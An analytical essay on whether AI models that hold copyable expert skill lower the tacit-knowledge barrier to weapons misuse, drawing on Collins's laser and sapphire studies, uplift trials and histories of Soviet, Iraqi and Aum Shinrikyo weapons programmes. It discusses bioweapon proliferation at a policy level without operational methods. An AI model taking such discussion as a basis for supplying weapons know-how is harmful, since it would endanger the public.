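# What cheap copying of expert AI skill means for misuse and proliferation

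## How scarce skill has limited misuse, and what copying changes

Some weapons are hard to make partly because few people know how to make them. The leading example is biological weapons, which are pathogens or toxins released on purpose to cause disease or death. The shortage of skilled people gives society unplanned protection, called the skill barrier. Since about 2023, AI companies, governments and scholars of weapons programmes have argued over whether artificial intelligence lowers this barrier. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns from a vast body of text and can answer technical questions in many fields at or near an expert's level. The model's skill is stored in a file, so it is easier to copy than a human expert's skill.

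The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*. The experts' main concern was that AI would make it easier for less-skilled people and states to develop one. These are opinions, though, and some people who have studied past weapons programmes closely are sceptical.

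Training experts takes a long time, and the clearest figures come from nuclear weapons. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, estimates that a US national laboratory needs roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the country had only 50 people at that level at the height of the Cold War. Each expert also trains few others. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, report that an American engineering professor graduates 7.8 new PhDs on average over a career. That rate is very high for the academic job market, as they point out, but over a thirty-year career it amounts to about one new specialist every four years.

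Training a leading AI model takes a vast number of chips, but the developer only has to do it once. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, treats the trained model as non-rival, like the findings of ordinary research, because the developer can deploy any number of instances with no further training cost. The chips used for training can then run many copies at the same time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats this as central to AI policy because the number of copies affects a new model's initial impact on the world. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), calls this sort of knowledge immortal because it "does not die when the hardware dies". A human weapons designer's judgement is lost when the designer dies, unless someone else has already learned it.

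Running the copies still costs money. A developer can get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question, but can then run fewer copies on the same chips. A thousand copies of one model also share whatever gaps the first one had. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may become correlated.

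### Two kinds of knowledge, and some terms

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has written down or stated in a form others can use, such as the contents of a textbook or a wiring diagram.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a skilled person uses but has not stated, or cannot state, in words. It includes tips nobody wrote down, manual skill gained through practice, and knowledge spread across a team that no single member has in full.

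Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the same distinction in 1995, based on how knowledge can be passed on. They defined explicit knowledge as knowledge that can move by "impersonal means, such as in written documents or computer files", and tacit knowledge as knowledge that cannot, or not entirely (quoted in Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb*, 2007). A trained model doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is a computer file, yet nobody wrote out what it contains, and nobody can read it as a set of instructions. If training has captured know-how that experts never put into words, then some knowledge that used to be tacit can now be copied as easily as a document. But if the user receives only text, that text is explicit knowledge, however good it is, and the user must still supply the tacit knowledge.

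A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Some developers keep their weights and sell access over the internet, while others release open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and alter. The difference matters for safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Monitoring and account checks need a company between the model and its user, which a downloaded model doesn't have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, says that several large developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models could help novices develop weapons.

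Researchers measure a model's help as uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. In uplift trials, a novice is a person with little or no laboratory experience. Some trials use in silico tasks, done on a computer, and others use wet-lab tasks, done by hand with living material.

### Misuse and proliferation

Misuse is using a model, or any other tool, to hurt people on purpose. Proliferation is growth in the number of actors who could do this, whether or not any of them does. Arms controllers have long applied the word "proliferation" to weapons and their materials. Carrigan argues that the spread of expertise is just as much of a problem, because people with the knowledge can make more of the materials.

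Most people who could do harm do not want to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes, as one reason for reassurance, that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a reason why this comfort may not last. Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and Amodei suspects that the two are negatively correlated. A person with the skill to cause a plague probably has many years of education, a career, a disciplined temperament and a great deal to lose. On this view, the skill barrier keeps the number of capable people small and also selects for people who are unusually unlikely to attack anyone.

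Some invented figures show how much this would matter. If 10,000 people have the skill and one in a million of them would use it to kill, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If ten million members of the general public have the same skill and one in 100,000 would use it to kill, the expected number is 100. That is 10,000 times as many attackers from a pool only 1,000 times as large.

Amodei's essay doesn't establish how strong the correlation is. It relies on an argument about character and a handful of cases, some of which count against the correlation, since the essay's list of skilled attackers includes a mathematician and a biodefence researcher. Amodei also concedes that there may be a gap between a model being useful in principle and bad actors actually using it, and calls this the best of the objections.

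### The argument, step by step

Put in order, the case for concern has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms need rare skill.
2. That skill has spread slowly among people.
3. AI models now hold much of it.
4. People can copy a model's skill cheaply.
5. What the model holds is enough, or nearly enough, for the person using it.
6. So the skill barrier falls.

A deskilling claim says that a new technology lets less skilled people do what once took experts. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces such claims back to the 1980s. Analysts made them about synthetic biology, then about gene editing, and now about AI. By this account, the earlier warnings overrated access to technology and underrated everything else that a weapons programme needs. This record is a fair reason to be suspicious of the claim about AI, but it does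 not settle the matter. The earlier technologies were tools for particular jobs, while a user can ask a language model about whatever has gone wrong in any part of the work. Premise 3 is therefore a new claim and needs its own evidence.

The evidence for premises 1 and 2 is historical. Researchers study what held back past weapons programmes and attempted attacks. They also look at what happened when a second group tried to repeat the first group's work, and whether it had the first group's people or only its documents. Dennis does this for nuclear weapons and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley for biological ones. These histories are detailed, but there are few of them, and most are about states that worked in secret long before language models existed.

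Evidence on premise 3 includes benchmarks, fixed sets of questions on which researchers compare a model's score with that of human specialists. Benchmarks are quick to repeat when a new model comes out, but they are a weaker guide to practice. Written questions cannot test manual skill, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

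Premise 4 is the easiest to check, because the price of running a model and the dates on which open-weight models catch up with closed ones are on record. People mainly dispute the pace.

The argument depends most on premise 5, and the most direct evidence on it comes from uplift trials. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between tasks with access to several AI models and tasks with the web alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked under only one condition. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two conditions. This measure is imperfect because participants knew which condition they were in,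 and the researchers could not rule out that some in the web-only condition had used a model elsewhere.

Wet-lab trials are closer to real weapons work, but they are harder to run. Testing whether AI helps with actual weapons work could break security laws or treaties, and the results might be dangerous to publish. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers therefore often use harmless proxy tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Someone then has to judge how well success at those tasks predicts success at weapons work.

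Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects premise 5, arguing that users with no grounding in the field cannot tell a sound instruction from a faulty one. Even faultless instructions provide only explicit knowledge, not manual skill or the experience needed to adapt a procedure to a different laboratory. The history of weapons programmes supports this argument well for documents, but its implications for an adviser that answers follow-up questions are less clear. When documents failed in the past, a visit from people who had done the work before often helped. A model that someone can question for weeks lies somewhere between a manual and such a visitor, and only experiments can show where.

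Amodei worries about this interactive help, in which a model takes a person of average ability through a long process over weeks or months and helps fix each failure. He compares it to technical support. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* (2026) goes further, stating that models can already help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025), at the research organisation RAND, argue against the sceptics that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they count on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

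The conclusion (step 6) follows in full only if the premises hold for every kind of skill that a given harm requires. A model might supply nine tenths of the know-how and leave a novice no closer to success, because the last tenth comes only with practice. A trained scientist who already has that practice might need only what the model supplies. Whether AI removes the skill barrier therefore depends on the kind of knowledge and the kind of user.

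Reports of attempted misuse are also relevant to step 6, but they are hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens report that the company saw the cases as evidence of significant dual-use research (work with both peaceful and harmful applications) with links to state actors of concern, not as a sign of imminent threats that its models had made possible. Intent was difficult to establish, and researchers can infer little about the cases a company misses from those it catches.

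### The other barriers

Besides skill, an attacker needs intent, materials, money and time, and has to keep the effort secret. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still pose significant challenges for novices. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* calls the move from design into the physical world "a significant pinch point". The Belfer Center agrees that physical bottlenecks still matter but thinks they are weakening.

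These obstacles also affect one another. Dennis judges that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme outright, but that it makes early failures more frequent and the work slower and more expensive. The delay gives other governments time to notice and respond, and much of the protection that scarce skill provides comes from this. A model that sped up learning would therefore weaken that protection even if it helped only those who would eventually have succeeded anyway. Secrecy has the opposite effect. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that covert programmes mostly start with little relevant expertise and then, for fear of detection, organise themselves in ways that hinder learning.

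Governments classify much of the data on AI misuse and proliferation, especially data on what states do with AI, and some developers withhold test results because they are sensitive. The discussion below uses only published study designs, success rates and arguments, and does not develop any method further.

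## Kinds of tacit knowledge and how people pass them on

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his favourite examples was the cyclist, who can stay upright for years without being able to say how, and may even believe a wrong theory about it.

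Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained why skilled people find their skill hard to describe. They rely on many small movements and cues while attending to something else. A batsman watches the ball, and loses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead. Polanyi thought recognition worked the same way. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is no use until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

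Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. In his view, a lesson succeeds only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out and, in doing so, discovers something the teacher was unable to say. He thought some of this could be described. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, although the pupil still has to find the knack of combining them. His argument leaves open how much of an expert's know-how someone could write down. The sociologist Harry Collins has worked on that question since the early 1970s, mostly by watching scientists try to copy one another.

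### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by running them at higher pressure. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced one that worked at atmospheric pressure, soon known as the TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric"). The laboratory had first run it in 1968, but it stayed secret for two years. The laser was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Success was also easy to recognise, because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

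Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He asked each one to name others, then checked the list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and the literature. These checks found no other laboratories. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

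Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had been in contact with a laboratory that already had one, through visits and telephone calls or through a move of staff. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved somebody working at the other laboratory for a long period. One visit was often not enough, and visitors who went home and failed then telephoned or went back.

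Scientists deliberately left some information out of the papers. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Universities feared that bigger laboratories would take their ideas, and one scientist said that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

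Other gaps were accidental, because the builders did not fully understand their own machines. One of them had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group found this precision impossible to achieve. A second British group had filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

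The best-known gap was the length of a wire. The laser needed a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, connected to the top electrode. Circuit diagrams do not show wire length, so builders who worked from a correct diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire was then too long, which gave it too much inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current), and the laser failed. Visitors to a working laboratory saw the capacitor mounted upside down in a metal frame, close to the electrode, and did the same at home. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, point out that visitors could copy this arrangement without anyone understanding inductance.

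The contact also had to be with somebody who had done the work. In two reports, people described failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. This gives some reason to doubt that a language model can pass on laboratory skill, since a model has many particulars but has never built anything. But two reports are thin evidence, and the comparison is loose because a go-between in 1971 could pass on only what one person had picked up, while developers train a model on text by thousands of people who have done such work.

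As Collins says, the case probably suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and few scientists had learned the relevant skills as students. He also allows that somebody could reinvent the laser without help. Documents also improved, and one later article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American laboratory set out to build from it, its staff first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

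### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins later studied a measurement that Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat (*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins, 2001). It was of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which indicates how long a crystal keeps ringing after it is set vibrating. Physicists wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A team at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million.

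A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and soon afterwards a Russian experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then spent three more weeks on a crystal Checkhov had left behind, hanging it in twenty different ways. Checkhov then looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999, and after another week, with about 90 hours in the laboratory, the group measured a Q of over 100 million. One of its members later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

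Much of what the Glasgow group needed was already in print, in a sense. The Moscow team's book mentioned that a fatty film should lie between the crystal and the thread holding it, and had a diagram in which the thread was very short. But a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic, and there were no words for the right amount of grease. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow group learned from watching him to use a short thread and to save the slowest pumping for the final run. Mostly they learned patience, because he would go on making tiny adjustments for days when they would once have accepted a low reading after a morning's work.

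They had also come to trust the Russian results before they had seen a high reading, and this trust kept them going through months of failure. Collins considers trust important because a beginner who does not know how hard a task is cannot tell whether to try again or give up.

Missing know-how caused only part of the twenty-year delay. The Cold War had also kept the two communities apart, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian claims. A visit was not strictly necessary either, since an Australian group briefly mentioned in July 1999 that it had repeated the result independently. This fits Dennis's view that missing tacit knowledge is more likely to slow a weapons programme than to stop it.

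### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from stating it, and arrives at three kinds.

**Relational tacit knowledge** is know-how that people could put into words but have not. They may be keeping it secret, or they may find it too much trouble to write down, as when an old warehouseman knows where everything is and nobody has made a catalogue. An expert may not realise that a learner lacks some small fact, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". An expert may also do something the right way out of habit and never notice that it matters.

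The laser wire began as a habit of this last sort, and it shows that putting a habit into words may take more than one attempt. Collins watched a physicist, Bob Harrison, build his first TEA laser. Harrison knew that the wires had to be "short" and made them short by his own standards, but the laser did not work. Experienced builders meant something much shorter. Physicists could replace the word with a number, 20 centimetres or less, only after they understood the wire's inductance. Anybody could then follow the advice without having met a laser builder.

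An item of relational knowledge takes seconds to pass on once both people know that it is missing, but finding out which item is missing can take months. Visits help because the learner sees things that neither person would have thought to mention. Collins holds that people can make any single item explicit, but never all of them at once, because new work keeps producing more.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers, Collins concedes that much of what the laser builders knew was relational. This weakens the laser study as evidence for a lasting barrier. The builders needed personal contact in 1971, but much of what they learned from it was the kind of knowledge that was later published.

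**Somatic tacit knowledge** is skill of hand, eye and body. Polanyi published a rule for balancing on a bicycle, under which a rider leaning at an angle α and moving at speed *v* must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/α. A faster rider needs a wider curve, and a rider who is leaning further needs a tighter one. Although the rule is explicit, it doesn't help a beginner, who can't calculate the curve quickly enough to stay upright.

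Collins imagines cycling on a small asteroid with almost no gravity. The bicycle would topple so slowly that the rider could look up the right steering angle in a booklet. On Earth, the skill stays tacit because human brains and reactions are too slow to follow such instructions in time. A machine with fast enough feedback can follow them. Collins adds that human bodies may also do some things that engineers cannot yet reproduce in other materials, though he sees nothing mysterious in this.

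People acquire somatic knowledge by practising, usually near someone who already has the skill. A teacher can shorten the practice but not replace it. The time needed varies with the skill and may be quite short for basic laboratory techniques. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak put it at days with supervision and weeks without.

**Collective tacit knowledge** belongs to a group, and people pick it up by living or working in that group. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding one through traffic also takes a sense of what other road users expect. Collins was a passenger in China in 2005 when his driver crossed to the wrong side of an elevated highway and left by the on-ramp to save a few hundred metres. The cars coming up the ramp parted and passed on either side, and the Chinese passengers saw nothing unusual in this. Collins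 notes that drivers in Britain react with rage to much smaller breaches.

He can describe these customs but does not think that a description amounts to a set of rules. Someone who follows a rule such as "do not walk too close to others in the street" has to know what counts as too close, which depends on the country, the hour and the crowd. Any further rule would raise the same problem, and customs also change. He therefore doubts that anyone can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some future genius might.

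This kind of tacit knowledge takes years to learn. According to Collins and Thorne, even after 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins still had a gap in his knowledge because he had never gone through the general apprenticeship in physics that they had.

The driving example is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because a foreign driver does not have to pass for a local. A cautious visitor with a few pages of advice will annoy people and waste time, but will usually arrive. Collins is interested in full fluency, and his theory does little to explain how much collective knowledge is enough for a particular purpose.

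Scholars of weapons programmes, including Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, also use "collective" or "communal" for know-how spread across a team or organisation. Some of this would be relational rather than collective in Collins's scheme, because each member could write down a part but nobody has asked them to. Jia and colleagues similarly say that communal knowledge can, in principle, turn out to be one of the other two kinds.

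Real work nearly always mixes all three kinds, and they feel the same to a learner. Collins thinks this is why earlier writers, himself included, failed to separate them. It also means that people cannot tell from a failed attempt at copying which kind was missing.

### Doing the work and talking about it

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with those who do it without being able to do it oneself. A good technical journalist or a project manager may have only interactional expertise.

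Interactional expertise includes understanding as well as facts. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that "language contains practice", so someone who spends long enough in a group's conversation absorbs much of its understanding. He tests this with Imitation Games, in which members of one group pretend to belong to another while a judge questions them. He maintains that after thorough immersion, people who have only talked can be indistinguishable in this test from people who have also done the work.

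A language model that produces only text has no contributory expertise at a laboratory bench, because it cannot handle anything. But where the work consists of writing or computing, as in programming or computational biology, talking well about the work is nearly the same as doing it, so a model can have both kinds of expertise.

Whether a model has full interactional expertise is harder to settle. If language contains practice, a system trained on vast amounts of language should have absorbed a good deal of it. Collins accepts that today's models come much closer to human socialisation than earlier AI did, but insists that learning from the internet is different. People learn first by speaking with their families, then in school, and then in small specialist groups.

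Collins and Thorne develop the argument with an experiment from 2014, in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a university professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and the style seemed wrong to them. They had learned to judge such things largely by talking with other specialists, and AI models have no access to those conversations.

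On this account, relational knowledge appears in speech before writing, so a model trained on text is always behind the people at the frontier. The two authors grant that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" from the written record alone. They also grant that models which learn from speech could master more tacit knowledge, but think this would be dangerous without the boundaries that expert groups keep around themselves. They were writing largely about models from spring 2025, which are old by the standards of this field.

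One of their examples is a reason not to apply the argument directly to biology. They give molecular biology as an example of a "hypernormal" science, one in which researchers agree so completely on procedures and assumptions that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They see no reason why machines should not contribute valuably to such sciences. They add in a note that molecular biology still rests on tacit knowledge, but they clearly do not regard it as closed to machines in the way that disputed frontier physics is.

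A broader reply draws on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which compares models with writing, print and internet search. These technologies give people access to what others have created, and the paper adds that models also reorganise it. On this view, a model does not have to belong to a community of experts to be useful to somebody outside it. Its usefulness depends on how much of the community's know-how has left traces in text.

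Much of the relational knowledge behind long-established techniques may already be in print. In Collins's theory, such knowledge moves from speech into print as a field matures, and a person who wants to repeat old work doesn't need knowledge from the frontier. This argument is weaker for work done in secret, because the spoken know-how of a classified programme may go decades without reaching any text that a developer could use for training.

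### What the theory predicts about help from a model

A model that communicates only in text should help most with relational knowledge, provided that somebody has written the missing item down. A paper gives its reader only what its author thought to include, but a person with a model can describe a failure and get back a small fact that experts seldom mention, taken from a thesis or an old forum post. Novices with a model should therefore clearly outperform novices with the web alone on problems whose answers are scattered through the written record. The advantage should shrink for things that a group has kept secret or has not noticed, unless the model can work them out from general theory, as a good physicist might have worked out the trouble with the long wire. If models did just as well on know-how that appears in no text, that would count against Collins and Thorne's account.

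Text should help only a little with somatic knowledge. A model's coaching can save some wasted practice, but a beginner cyclist who gets the good advice to look ahead and not down at the ground will still fall off. In a wet-lab trial, then, access to a model should make little difference to steps that depend on hand and eye, while earlier practice should make a large one. People with trained hands should also turn the same advice into results more often than novices do. The prediction would fail if novices using a model matched trained people at manual work after no more practice than the web-only group had. A trial that found no benefit would be weaker evidence for the theory than this result would be against it, because novices can also fail through lack of time or poor questions. A model that watches through a camera is a separate case, since it can point at what is wrong, as a visiting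 expert would.

A model will probably help least with collective knowledge. It can describe the customs of a laboratory or trade as they appeared in its training text. But its advice is likely to be wrong when the right choice depends on how a particular place works now, and a user who has never belonged to such a group may not notice. Members of an experienced group should therefore gain more from a model than people working alone, and their lead should grow as tasks require more judgement. If isolated users with a model learned to make these judgements as well as the group's members, Collins would be wrong about the kind of knowledge he considers hardest to put into words.

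## How slowly weapons skill has spread among people

The laser builders and the sapphire physicists worked mostly in the open, on modest budgets. Weapons programmes have usually had more money and staff, and some have had a government's full backing, but weapons skills have also spread slowly. Scholars disagree about how much of the delay came from a lack of skill and how much from secrecy, bad management or war.

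Much of the detailed evidence on biological weapons comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. She and a colleague recorded an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes, interviewing technicians, managers and administrators as well as scientists. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) draws on that history and compares the two programmes with three smaller secret ones, run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) review the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, which also prints her reply. The reviewers admire the book but raise some serious objections.

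### Moving the Soviet anthrax weapon

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military institute in Sverdlovsk and killed about 70 people. The authorities cut back the work there and continued it at a new plant near Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) reports that construction began in 1982, and that the plant employed 350 people in 1984 and about 800 by 1991.

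The Stepnogorsk staff received extensive protocols and samples of the agent but still could not produce the weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that they filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three years of further experiments. The staff needed five years to achieve production, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

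The published dates conflict. In her reply to the reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that Stepnogorsk completed the production process in the early 1980s. Bozheyeva and colleagues date the finished agent to 1988. The later date seems more likely, because the plant was still under construction in 1982 and the director who led the research arrived only at the end of 1983. Counting the five years from his arrival also gives 1988. That would make the three years of adaptation part of the five, although Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's wording could also mean that they were additional.

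Russia's help also went well beyond a visit. Between 1984 and 1987, core specialists and equipment moved from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk. The new director had already run another facility in the programme, and his deputy came from a military institute. The plant invited talented young scientists from Russia, and leading institutes ran special courses for new staff. Even with about as much support as a secret programme could arrange, the transfer took about five years.

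Some of those years were spent putting up buildings and hiring people, though, rather than learning. The Soviet authorities also wanted a plant that could produce the agent on an industrial scale if war came, which is far beyond what a small group would attempt. Someone content with a cruder result would have less to learn, but we can't tell from Stepnogorsk how much less.

### Experts who had to learn again

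Leading civilian scientists also needed years to learn weapons work. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* describes Vector, a Soviet virus institute founded in the 1970s. Its first staff included highly regarded virologists, with a famous smallpox expert as director, but none of them had worked on weapons. They took about five years to become competent at weapons work, even though weapons scientists from another institute trained them.

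The American programme had no such teachers when it began during the Second World War. It recruited from Harvard, MIT and Cornell, and its veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took about two decades before they felt they knew their agents well enough to use them as weapons. The gap between five years and twenty suggests that experienced teachers save a lot of time. This is weak evidence, because the two programmes differed in many other ways and "knew enough" is a loose standard to apply decades later.

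Nuclear weapons skill is also slow to acquire. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites interview research from the mid-1990s which found that it takes five to ten years to turn a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist. Dennis estimates roughly ten years for a creative designer, at the top of that range.

She also told Hear This Idea that skill with one biological agent helps little with another. A programme that switched agents therefore lost much of what its staff had learned. But some general laboratory skill must carry over, since she expects trained biologists to learn weapons work faster than complete beginners.

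One of her interviews shows how poorly experts can judge the difficulty of their own work. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to talk through the job from beginning to end. At each stage he added something the group would have to know, or another specialist it would need, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists did the same. Collins's theory predicts this of people who have stopped noticing what they know. But her questions led them towards the second answer, and a long list of requirements doesn't show that nobody could meet them.

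Kathleen Vogel reached similar conclusions in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, which studied a former production facility in Kazakhstan. She found that the relevant skills were not readily available and lay in the accumulated experience of the people who had worked there. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Vogel is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's closest collaborator and the two have published together.

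### Iraq

Iraq's first attempt at biological weapons, in the 1970s, achieved little. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, dates the programme's restart to 1983. In 1984 a microbiologist with a new British doctorate took over the research team, and in 1986 Iraq adopted a five-year plan to produce finished weapons. In 1990, with war approaching, the leadership ordered a crash programme. By mid-January 1991 Iraq had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

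These weapons would probably have destroyed the agent inside them or spread it badly. UN inspectors later concluded that Iraq was still years away from mastering dispersal. Iraq had worked on the weapons for seven years, with state money and imported equipment, yet its own missile commander regarded them as weapons of terror with no military use.

Even the size of the Iraqi programme is uncertain. Smithson estimates that about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians took part, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book gives about 100. They may have counted different groups. Such a large gap, after years of inspections and the capture of Iraqi records, suggests that all of these numbers are best treated as approximate.

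Explanations for the poor result differ too. According to Smithson, Iraq attracted top graduates to the programme in the 1970s by offering graduate study and travel abroad, but by the mid-1980s loyalty to the ruling party mattered more than grades or technical skill. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, a reviewer in Eden and colleagues, thinks Iraq began with a reasonably strong scientific base and wasted it. He suggests that Soviet scientists did better because their programme was so large and fragmented that Moscow could not control all of them, whereas the Iraqis "had nowhere to hide" from Saddam Hussein.

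Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this. She replies that party and secret-police officials interfered in every Soviet facility, and that South Africa's programme had complete freedom from political control, which its director used to enrich himself. She blames Iraq's failure on violent interference, interruptions, secrecy, poor organisation and staff without the right expertise.

Her answer is a good objection to any single-cause explanation, but it also makes her own theory hard to test. With five programmes and at least as many possible causes, nobody can work out how much each cause contributed. Iraq's engineers were also still testing new delivery systems when the war began, so its record is evidence of slow progress, but not strong evidence about whether the programme would eventually have succeeded.

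### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the most often cited case in arguments about terrorists. The group was rich, had its own premises and worked for years with little police interference. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book estimates that the group spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons, and finds that it failed at every stage.

She puts lack of skill first, saying that the people involved had no suitable expertise and that the head of the work had trained in a different area of biology. The leaders made this worse by punishing failure, which led staff to report false results. Secrecy also did damage. Philip Egert, another reviewer in Eden and colleagues, notes that the group lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

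In his own summary, Egert gives more weight to management. He says the Iraqi and South African programmes failed because they chose people for loyalty, made decisions out of fear, organised themselves to avoid detection and had ignorant or deluded leaders. He adds that the same faults were worse in Aum, which had no state behind it. He and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley hardly disagree about what happened. She treats bad management and secrecy as reasons the group never acquired the skill, so both explanations are partly about the same failures.

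Aum's biological programme produced nothing usable, but its chemical programme made the nerve agent sarin, which members released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Both programmes had the same leaders, the same money and the same need for secrecy, so management and secrecy cannot fully explain the biological failure. However, the chemical team had a trained chemist, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the biological work was harder or the group had the wrong people for it.

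Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that Aum, with its resources and stable surroundings, "operated more like a state than most terrorist groups". Its failure therefore suggests that poorer groups constantly on the run would be even less likely to succeed. But Aum drew its staff from its own believers, and we can't tell from one group how different people would have done.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be "uninvented"

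In 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi questioned the common claim that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb, in an article based partly on interviews with American weapons designers. The designers said that calculations and computer models did not settle whether a new design would work, and that they also relied on judgement learned from older colleagues and from the results of real tests.

If that is right, the ability to build the bomb depends partly on people who are still doing the work. If every country stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons, and the last designers retired without training successors, a later group would have the documents but would have to rediscover much of what the designers knew. MacKenzie and Spinardi meant "uninvention" in this limited sense. The later group would still know that a bomb was possible, so it would start with a large advantage over the original inventors.

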